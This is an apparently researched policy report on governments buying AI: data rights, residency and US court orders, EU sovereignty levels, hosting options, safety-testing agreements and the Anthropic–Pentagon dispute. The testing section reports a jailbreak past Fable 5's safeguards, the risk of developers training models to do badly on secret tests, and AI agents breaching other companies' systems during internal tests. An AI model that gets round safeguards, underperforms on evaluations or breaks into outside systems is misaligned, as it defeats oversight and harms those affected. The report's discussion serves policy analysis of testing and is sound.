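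Buyers reply that weak rights make them pay twice, once for the work and again for permission to use it or for another supplier to redo it. Officials at all five agencies GAO studied struggled to establish data ownership and intellectual property rights. GAO had earlier found that a lack of data rights for weapons systems raised maintenance costs and left forces less ready.

Proposals for an Army project to put AI targeting in a new combat vehicle included licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year. Officials said this would have cost more than $500 million a year, and the Army rejected the offer. GAO does not report that public money had funded the software, so the case is better evidence that yearly licences can be expensive than that taxpayers pay twice for the same software.

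The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Developers mostly fear that the government will give their work to a competitor, as the British guidance also notes. Most of Bowne's interviewees accepted that a government might need more access than a commercial customer, for example to check training data for bias, if it paid fairly and kept the material from third parties. The interviewees complained that officials often asked for everything because they could not explain what they needed. Officials on Maven, a Pentagon project that uses AI to find possible targets in images, had this trouble too. They still wanted more training after a two-day meeting on data rights, but they wrote more specific terms into later contracts.

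The Defense Department has a sensible rule that officials should generally negotiate for more rights only if they need to share the work outside government, or if competition would probably save more than the rights cost. For example, if a supplier wants $1 million for the right to show its code to rivals, and competition would cut a $6 million renewal by 10%, the department would spend $1 million to save $600,000. The department could instead write a good test set, keep it private and invite rivals to beat the current supplier's score without seeing that supplier's code.

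## Does keeping data in the country keep it under the country's control?

A public body can own its data and still lose control over it. Whatever the contract says about ownership, a foreign court may order the supplier to hand over a copy, or a foreign government may order it to stop the service. Governments often respond by asking for data residency, which means storing the data inside the country. This gives local courts and regulators power over the servers, but a foreign government can still give orders to a supplier based in its own territory.

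### Five kinds of control

| Question | What mostly decides it | Does data residency settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the data sit? | The location of servers and backups | Yes, if the promise includes logs and backups |
| Where does the model run? | The data centre that handles each request | Only if the promise covers processing as well as storage |
| Whose courts can demand the data? | Where the supplier and its parent company are based, as well as where the data sits | No |
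| Who can read it in practice? | Who holds the encryption keys and can enter the running system | No |
| Who can stop or change the service? | Who controls the model, its updates and its licences | No |

Because GOV.UK Chat reaches Claude through AWS's Ireland region, a question typed in London leaves the UK before the model processes it. If AWS offered the same model in a British data centre, DSIT could keep that processing in the UK. But AWS would still be an American company, and Anthropic could still withdraw the model.

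### How an American court order reaches data in Europe

The US law that European governments discuss most is the CLOUD Act, short for Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data. Congress passed it in March 2018, after Microsoft had refused to give US investigators emails stored in Dublin. The act would apply, for example, if American prosecutors investigating a fraud wanted documents that a French town hall keeps with a US cloud company in Paris.

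1. The prosecutors establish that the company falls under US jurisdiction. Any company based in the United States does, and so may a foreign company that does enough business there.
2. They obtain a warrant or subpoena. To get the contents of documents they normally need a warrant, for which a judge must find good reason to expect evidence of a crime.
3. The company works out whether it has the documents in its possession, custody or control. If it does, their location makes no difference. An American parent that can obtain files from its French subsidiary probably controls them.
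4. The company can ask the court to cancel or narrow the order, for example because handing over the documents would break European privacy law. The judge can take that conflict into account but need not rule in the company's favour.
5. If the challenge fails, the company hands over the documents. A court can also forbid it to tell the customer for a time.

These orders apply to particular investigations and do not let American officials browse a foreign government's files. Intelligence agencies have separate powers, notably under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows surveillance of foreigners abroad.

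The main risk is that a foreign government could compel a provider to hand over data, and Microsoft confirmed this risk to the French Senate on 10 June 2025. Senators asked Anton Carniaux, its director of public and legal affairs in France, about data from UGAP, a central purchasing body that serves schools and town halls. Carniaux could not guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never reach US authorities without French approval, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. Microsoft's representatives said, "If we are compelled, we provide the data," according to ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act*.

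Microsoft says it would challenge an American demand for European data, according to Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU*. Carniaux also told the senators that no such transfer had yet happened, so the testimony establishes only a legal risk. That risk matters little for a town's library loans, but a tax authority's files on a multinational company could be useful in an American criminal case.

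Buying through a local company does not remove the risk. Microsoft told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, that it leaves bidding for public contracts to resellers, integrators and service firms. A town hall may therefore have a contract with a French company while Microsoft controls the servers.

### What encryption can do when a model must read the text

According to BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle*, Microsoft promises customers of its Sovereign Public Cloud that their data will stay in Europe, that European staff will control access to it, and that customers will fully control the encryption. The last promise offers the most protection against a warrant, because if the town hall alone holds the key, Microsoft can hand over only scrambled files. The CLOUD Act does not require a company to be able to unscramble what it stores.

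A language model, however, can't usefully process text encrypted this way. The town hall has to decrypt a document and send it over an encrypted connection to the supplier's server, which decrypts it again and processes it in memory. The supplier's machines hold the readable text for those few seconds, and may hold it much longer if the supplier keeps logs.

A short retention period can protect a ministry better than a data centre in the country. Suppose the ministry stores 100,000 encrypted case files and sends 200 of them to a model each day. If the supplier deletes each request at once, a warrant served the following week produces no readable files. If the supplier keeps requests for 30 days, as AWS may do with Anthropic's newest models, it could have 6,000 files to hand over.

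Confidential computing reduces the exposure further. The chip encrypts its own memory and sends the customer proof of which software it is running. The customer's system releases the decryption key only if the proof matches software the customer has approved. This makes it very hard for the cloud company's staff to read the text, even while the model is processing it. The ministry still has to trust the chip's maker, usually an American company, and whoever wrote the approved software. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data while it stays encrypted, but it is still far too slow for everyday use with large language models. None of these methods prevents a supplier from switching the service off.

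### When a government or a supplier cuts off access

A dispute over one email account made many European officials take that possibility seriously. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan being disconnected. The two versions leave some doubt about whether Microsoft or the court made the final decision, but either way Khan lost access because of American sanctions, not because of where his emails were stored.

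The clearest case involving AI came a year later. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department cited national security. The American Bazaar reported that the order applied to foreign governments, companies and individuals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

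Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied with a US order limiting foreign access. It also asked AWS to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. A ministry that used Fable 5 in a European data centre lost access too.

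The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 the next day and added cybersecurity safeguards to the model (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The models came back with "some potentially onerous restrictions", according to Hof.

The interruption lasted about two and a half weeks, and Anthropic's other models kept working. A service like GOV.UK Chat, which used an earlier version of Claude, would not have needed Fable 5. The order was still a serious warning for foreign governments because it took effect with almost no notice and they had no part in the talks that ended it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US request that delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 likewise limited the model to vetted partners.

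Developers sometimes hold models back on their own initiative. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before others had a model so capable of hacking. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause on the general release of new frontier models until the company improves its filters against misuse. Customers keep the models they already have.

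There are good safety reasons for both decisions, and a government may well agree with them. But a ministry without access to Mythos Preview could not use it to look for flaws in its own systems, while the organisations Anthropic had chosen could. Neither local hosting nor a guarantee of continued service helps a ministry that has no access to the model. It can only negotiate for early access or rely on models from elsewhere.

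### The European Commission's sovereignty levels

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has tried to turn concerns about foreign control into requirements that buyers can check. It introduced its Cloud Sovereignty Framework in October 2025, in a tender for cloud services for EU institutions. Evaluators assess each bid against eight objectives, including legal exposure, control of data and AI, daily operations and the supply chain. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* defines five levels, known as SEALs:

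- **SEAL-0:** Companies outside the EU have exclusive control of the service, under foreign law.
- **SEAL-1:** EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce.
- **SEAL-2:** The customer controls its data and encryption, but the service depends on foreign technology in important ways.
- **SEAL-3:** Foreign companies have only marginal control.
- **SEAL-4:** The EU has complete control, with no critical foreign dependencies.

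A service's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any objective. A provider with SEAL-3 for operations and SEAL-2 for legal exposure therefore gets SEAL-2 overall. A good record on energy use can't make up for foreign control. The buyer sets a minimum level and then uses a more detailed score to compare the bids that reach it.

The Commission required SEAL-2 for its own tender. At that level, the service must keep running if the provider loses access to the underlying foreign technology, but it may no longer get updates or security patches. That would be acceptable for a few weeks, but after a year without patches the service might not be safe to use. SEAL-3 requires AI designed in the EU and a complete guarantee of continued operation.

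In April 2026 the Commission used the framework to award contracts worth €180 million, and most of the winners reached SEAL-3, according to BlackBerry, which sells security software. Cloud services can therefore reach SEAL-3, but ordinary storage and computing are much easier to buy in Europe than a frontier model. The Commission concedes that SEAL-4 is not realistic today because Europe depends on foreign chips and other hardware. It also found that checking bidders' declarations about themselves took evaluators a lot of work.

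Other public bodies can choose whether to use this framework. The Commission wants to make a similar system compulsory through the Cloud and AI Development Act, which it proposed on 3 June 2026. The proposal has four "Union assurance levels", and the European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists their conditions.

| Level | Who could qualify | Some of the conditions |
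|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any provider established in the EU, including a foreign company's subsidiary | Infrastructure and customer data stay in the EU unless the public body asks otherwise |
| 2 | The same providers, after an audit | Staff are in the EU; the provider prevents foreign access to data and foreign disruption of the service |
| 3 | Providers under EU control, or from countries that the Commission recognises | Staff are EU citizens |
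| 4 | Providers under EU control only | The provider has effective control over all software components |

Level 1 mostly requires data residency. Nearly all cloud providers that sell to the public sector would have to meet it, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). Governments would require higher levels for some services after assessing the risks in sectors such as healthcare, energy and defence.

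Level 2 would be the hardest to apply to American AI. A US-controlled provider would have to show that no foreign government could disrupt its service, and that its parent could not make it enforce foreign sanctions that EU or national law does not recognise. Nine days after the Commission published the proposal, the US order cut off customers everywhere from Fable 5. A provider could hardly rule out such disruption for a model like Fable 5 unless it held the weights and could lawfully keep running them.

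According to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, a US company acting alone effectively cannot qualify for Level 3, because technical safeguards do not change who controls the company. A joint venture with a European partner is more realistic.

The proposal has critics on both sides. Peters (2026), writing for the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, objected in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* that the rules discriminate against foreign companies. The United States also prefers American AI in federal purchasing, so Europe would not be alone in favouring domestic suppliers. The preference in the EU's award criteria would also be modest. Covington, the law firm behind Inside Global Tech, reads the proposal as giving contributions to European technology at most 15 of the 120 points a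 bid can score.

Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) argues that the rules are too weak to change much. About 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1 without a full risk assessment, and the largest US cloud companies could still qualify for level 2. The levels also cover software but not hardware. At level 2 and above, the proposal forbids foreign companies from training AI on data generated by the use of a service, but it doesn't clearly protect all the data that customers put in.

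The Open Future critique is the stronger one on control. Level 1 would leave most public services exposed to the CLOUD Act and to orders like the one in June. That may be reasonable for a parks department, but it means the act would not end Europe's dependence on American providers. The Commission says European companies' share of their home cloud market fell from about 29% in 2017 to about 15% in 2022.

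No public body has to follow the new rules yet. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November, still describes the act as a proposal. Members of the European Parliament called in November for it to give Europe more control over essential technologies, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). The levels could change a good deal before Parliament and the member states agree on a text. Member states have failed once to agree on similar criteria, for the EU's cloud security certificate, according to Hogan Lovells' *The EU’s Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*.

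### Four ways to host a model

| Arrangement | Cost | Capability | What the buyer still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firm with local data residency | Usually the lowest, sometimes with a premium for local processing | Close to the supplier's full range | The supplier's decisions and US orders |
| US model run by a domestic operator | Higher, because the operator needs its own data centres and staff | High, but new models may arrive late | US updates, licences and export rules |
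| Domestic developer | Depends on the deal, with extra cost if the buyer hosts the model | Good, but usually behind the leading US models | The developer's survival and ownership; foreign chips |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | High fixed cost, low cost for each extra use | Often some months behind the leading closed models | Foreign chips, and other organisations' decisions to publish new models |

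Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud is an example of a US firm storing data locally. It suits most routine work because customers get up-to-date products without having to run anything themselves. But Microsoft must obey American orders, as Carniaux's testimony made clear.

In September 2025, OpenAI and SAP, Germany's largest software company, announced a different arrangement called "OpenAI for Germany", planned for 2026. Public employees would use OpenAI's models through Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that runs Microsoft's cloud technology in German data centres. A German operator is harder for an American court to reach, particularly if neither Microsoft nor OpenAI can access the data. The service would still depend on both American companies, Microsoft for the cloud software and OpenAI for the models.

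France has more experience with this approach. S3NS runs Google's technology, and Bleu runs Microsoft's. The French cybersecurity agency certifies cloud services under its SecNumCloud scheme, which includes protection against foreign laws. But according to Hogan Lovells, the agency has acknowledged that certification has limits when a French company depends on American technology. S3NS can keep foreign staff from accessing the data, but it still depends on Google for new versions of the software.

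An operator that holds a copy of the model's weights is in a stronger position than one that passes requests to the developer. Even so, the June order covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports from the United States. An operator with its own copy might have been able to keep the model running, but it would have needed legal advice on whether it could give a new ministry access.

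In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris developer, for models that run on French infrastructure. The CLOUD Act might apply to some of Mistral's activities, because the company also does business in the United States. But if the ministry runs the models on its own machines, Mistral has no military data to hand over. France has given up some capability for this, since the strongest public models come from American companies. France also depends on Mistral staying in business and under European control, which is why the Commission's framework asks evaluators to consider the likelihood of a takeover.

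A public body that runs an open-weight model itself doesn't need a continuing relationship with the developer. The French government's digital directorate, for example, built Albert, a set of AI tools for civil servants, on open-weight models from Meta and Mistral. Meta is American, but it can't switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded. The best open-weight models are now Chinese. A ministry that runs one on an isolated network does not send its data to China, though it still has to test the model for hidden faults and political bias.

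Self-hosting a model costs more than renting one at low volumes. Suppose a ministry uses two billion tokens a month. Renting a model at €5 per million tokens would cost it €10,000 a month. To run its own, it would need two servers, in case one fails, at €25,000 a month each, and three engineers at €10,000 a month each, for a total of €80,000 a month. The two options cost the same at 16 billion tokens a month, and self-hosting is cheaper above that, if the servers can handle that much work. Several ministries could share the servers to reach that volume.

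A ministry could also rent the stronger model for daily work and keep a smaller open-weight model ready as a fallback. Suppose an interruption like the one in June takes half an hour a day from each of 500 caseworkers for 12 working days. At €60 an hour, the ministry loses €180,000. A fallback costing €20,000 a month, or €240,000 a year, would not pay for itself even if it prevented that entire loss every year. An older model from the same supplier might fill the gap at no extra cost, as it could have in June. The fallback makes more sense for an emergency call centre or a benefits system that people rely on for rent, where even a few days' outage could do serious harm. For these services, the ministry should also practise switching to it.

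## What safety testing can a government secure by agreement?

A government can host a model within its borders without knowing whether the model could help someone hack a power company or design a weapon. To find out, it needs specialist staff and, before the model is released, the developer's permission, which governments usually get through a testing agreement. American and British officials have had early access to many of the strongest models through such agreements, but developers still decide which models to submit and how to respond to the findings.

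### How a testing agreement works

Suppose a developer lets a government testing body use a new model a few weeks before giving it to a few outside partners. The testers use the model over a secure connection, so the weights need not leave the company. They measure what it can do in areas such as hacking and biology, and try to get past the safeguards meant to stop it from helping with dangerous tasks. They send their findings to the company, which may fix the problems, delay the launch or go ahead anyway.

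Developers frequently give CAISI, the US testing body, models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. The public version of a model may fail a hacking test because it refuses to try. Testers learn little from that refusal about the damage the model could do if someone got round the safeguards or stole the weights. They therefore need a version with reduced or removed safeguards to measure the model's ability, as well as a version with safeguards in place to measure how well they work.

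Testers also need time. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If setup takes a week, testing two weeks and writing up the results another week, a 30-day window leaves the company two days to fix what the testers found. With 14 days, the testers would be halfway through testing when the partners got the model. With 90, the company would have to hold back a finished product while competitors released theirs, or submit an unfinished one that might behave differently from the final version.

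Developers worry about leaks, because testers may learn how a model works or where its safeguards are weak. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) makes access to models subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. But the order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer that wants a remedy for a leak needs a separate signed agreement. A federal statute also makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority. Even so, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that malicious actors might target federal systems that hold sensitive details about many models.

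The table compares CAISI's agreements with the scheme under the order.

| Term | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those the company submits | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability, if the company takes part |
| When | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Who tests | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | Mainly national security agencies |
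| Who sees the results | The government and the company; publication is optional | The government, which shares them with developers "as appropriate" |
| Must the developer act on a finding? | No | No |

### American agreements since 2024

CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements gave CAISI access to major new models before and after release. A spokesperson said in May 2026 that both partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May brought the number of companies to five.

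By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It had averaged about two a month since the first agreements, a respectable rate for a voluntary scheme. The total does not show how often a company changed anything as a result. NIST credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" but gives no examples.

Outsiders have little other information about the tests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about them. CAISI published some work, including an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Days after Trump signed the June order, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

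The order also gave the leading role to other agencies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-making, decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The test is classified. It concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model with dangerous biological knowledge but modest hacking skills could fall outside the scheme. CAISI could still examine such a model under its own agreements.

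The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not rely on developers for money, assess the models first and that government agencies still make the final decision. The added assessment would use up part of a 30-day window, but several of these centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff.

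The administration finalised the tests in early August without immediately disclosing what it would measure or how it would report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). On 9 September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of policy advocates, asked the president to release the framework. It was still unpublished the next day, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train its model to do badly on them. It is harder to see why the scheme's rules should be secret too.

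### What the Fable tests missed

Anthropic's Fable 5 was tested unusually heavily before its launch on 9 June 2026. The US government, Britain's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total testing its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took the model offline, because Amazon researchers had found a narrower way past the safeguards.

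Anthropic replied that weaker public models could do everything the researchers had got Fable to do. The Center for AI Safety was less reassured, because Anthropic had judged the version without these safeguards too risky for general release, so an easy way around them could matter a great deal. This finding may have been minor, but the next one might not be, so the two positions are compatible.

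Testers will always miss some weaknesses. Suppose one attempt in 50,000 gets past a safeguard. Testers who make 10,000 attempts have about an 82% chance of finding nothing, but a million attempts by the public would succeed about 20 times. A good result before release is therefore weak evidence that nobody will find a way through later, so a testing body also needs access after release.

CAISI used that kind of access to test both the original safeguards and the improved ones, and its researchers agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The new safeguard blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary programming.

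The episode also suggests that Washington may be able to stop a model, although the testing agreements gave it no such power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to Politico reporting cited by Bove. The government then used export law in a way that Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) examined its legal basis. Export controls are a poor substitute for a power over releases, because they restrict foreigners' access and a dangerous model can do as much harm when Americans use it.

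### Britain's access

AISI's access to models rests on voluntary agreements and depends partly on the US government. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release. It has since reversed that decision, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October covered in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). While the request stood, an American company that kept a promise to Britain risked displeasing its own government.

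AISI can tell a developer and British ministers what it finds, but it cannot use a voluntary agreement to make the developer strengthen a safeguard or withdraw a model.

### What the agreements leave out

No American agreement or order requires a company to submit every model. The Congressional Research Service says the June scheme could fall short if major developers decline to take part, the government defines covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. Meta was not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May. Foreign developers have even less reason to join, and once they publish a model's weights, a government can test the model but cannot recall it.

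Participation may be less voluntary for some companies than for others. TechTarget questions whether a supplier bidding for government contracts could really refuse. A purchasing agency can also write safety terms into its contracts, but those terms apply only to what the agency buys.

Governments and legislators spent much of 2026 discussing stronger rules. The June order's testing provisions may not be read as authorising mandatory licensing or approval before release. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

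Senate negotiators have considered a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A Republican objection stopped a separate safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A week later, Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the commerce committee, published her own principles, which include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). All three were still proposals in early October.

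Coverage is weakest for models that a company uses only internally. The June order counts its 30 days back from a planned release to partners, so a developer that never plans a release could use a model for months, including to build the next one, without the 30 days starting. California has gone further than the federal government. A law signed in 2025 requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use and to report the most serious safety incidents, but this does not give the state access to the models.

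#### Incidents during a company's own tests

Models can also harm outsiders while a company is still testing them, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into another company's systems. Rozen reports that, days before the administration finalised its hacking tests, Anthropic disclosed that its AI tools had also breached other companies' systems.

A government review just before release comes too late to prevent an accident during the company's own tests. If one happens, the affected organisation needs to be told promptly. In June, Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks (ways past a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse. Neither category clearly covers a mistake by one of its own models during an internal test. An agreement could easily close this gap by requiring the company to notify anyone affected by such a mistake within a fixed number of days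 after discovering it.

#### How serious is a finding, and who gets the model first?

Testers and developers have no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. After the dispute over Fable, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

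A jailbreak would score low on all four counts if an expert needed three days to get the model to find one flaw that free tools already detect. A single sentence that is already circulating online and unlocks many attacks beyond the ability of weaker models would score high on all four. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same as Fable, the Amazon finding would score low on the first count.

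In June, a shared scale would have given both sides something specific to argue about. But the companies drafting the scale would have their own models rated on it, and it covers how developers should respond without covering when a government should step in. A testing agreement could adopt the scale and set a deadline for fixing the problems found at each level.

The June order also lets the government help developers choose the trusted partners that get a model early. These partners can look for flaws in their own systems before attackers have an equally capable model. The order gives no public criteria for choosing partners, so a hospital or water company that is left out has no published standard to appeal to. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria. In late June, according to Bove, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies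 and federal agencies, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners.

### Should testing be compulsory?

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that it gets governments more help than a legal demand would. A law can compel a company to give testers access to its model, but it is much harder to compel its engineers to point out where the model is most likely to fail. A company also has less reason to volunteer findings if it expects officials to use them against it. Anthropic has promised technical staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for their research, and early copies of its reports on misuse.

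The European Union's experience supports this argument, since its AI Office has legal powers but has still struggled to get access to some models. Agreements are also quicker to change than laws. NIST says CAISI's agreements are flexible enough to adapt as AI advances. A statute that specified a particular hacking test could be out of date within months.

One argument for a statute is that a voluntary scheme tests only the developers that agree to it, and they may be the ones that need testing least. A voluntary scheme also puts a company at a disadvantage if it waits for results while a rival launches, whereas a legal duty would impose the same delay on both.

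Companies could gain from a statute too. The government's order stopping Fable took effect immediately, and the letter containing it gave no specific details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic. The company said at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process grounded in technical facts. Anthropic has an interest in criticising an order against itself, but customers who lost the model would also have benefited from notice and published reasons.

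Members of Congress have drafted several versions of such a duty. A 2025 House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. The draft Great American AI Act would require independent audits of frontier developers, according to the Center for AI Safety. An audit of the whole company could cover models used only internally, which a test tied to a release would miss. The Senate negotiators' draft would add a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, Stan reported.

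Rules like these can favour incumbents, particularly if the leading companies help to write them. If complying cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in sales would spend 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, and a start-up with $100 million in sales would spend 20%. An established company can also rely on income from its existing products during a 90-day review, which a challenger with a single model may be unable to do.

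A law can reduce this problem by applying only to models above a published level of capability, so that most start-ups never have to comply. The government could also pay for the tests. Neither step would help a challenger that had just reached the frontier and was short of cash.

But the voluntary scheme favours incumbents too. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at the White House meeting on the new framework in August, and that smaller developers were unhappy that the rules were private. A small company that hasn't seen the rules can't estimate the cost of complying with them or challenge a decision in court, as it could under a statute.

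On balance, the evidence supports a narrow law alongside the agreements. CAISI and AISI have shown that cooperation can produce serious technical work, and a law should leave them free to decide with developers how to test. It should require developers to submit their most capable models, including those used internally, set deadlines for reporting incidents, and allow the government to delay a release for a limited time. No agreement has secured any of these. The government should have to give written reasons for a delay, and the company should be able to appeal quickly to a court. Decisions to delay would still depend on officials' judgement, and the dispute over Fable suggests that officials and developers will often disagree about how serious a finding is.

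## Who decides what a government may use the model for?

A government that has tested a model and agreed a price can still disagree with the developer about how it may use the model. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, labeled Anthropic a risk to national security over such a disagreement. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human control. Two federal courts have since ruled on the label, one against the government and one for it.

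### From a prototype contract to a blacklist

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototype AI tools for the armed forces. Each contract was worth up to $200 million.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of Anthropic's dealings with the Defense Department, and sets out facts that neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The usage policy for this work allowed more than the commercial one, including offensive cyber operations, but it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous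 warfare. While those limits were in force, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for generative AI. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow it to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, began exchanging draft wording by email in December. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

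Amodei objected to surveillance because, he said, nobody had written the law with AI in mind. He also objected to autonomous weapons, saying Claude was not yet reliable enough given how grave a mistake could be.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

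President Trump acted before the deadline, ordering every federal agency at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology and giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this ban would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its payroll. The government later conceded that no statute authorised the ban.

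Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes, two answers

The department had based the designation on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Blocks the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the first designation while the case continues |
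| 8 April | Court of appeals, Washington, D.C. | Declines to suspend the second designation |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Finds the order, the ban and the first designation unlawful |
| 25 September | Court of appeals, Washington, D.C. | Upholds the second designation by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found that the government's whole case for the designation was a four-page memorandum by Michael, written one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the department has deployed it. The model does not change by itself, and the department tests each new version before using it.

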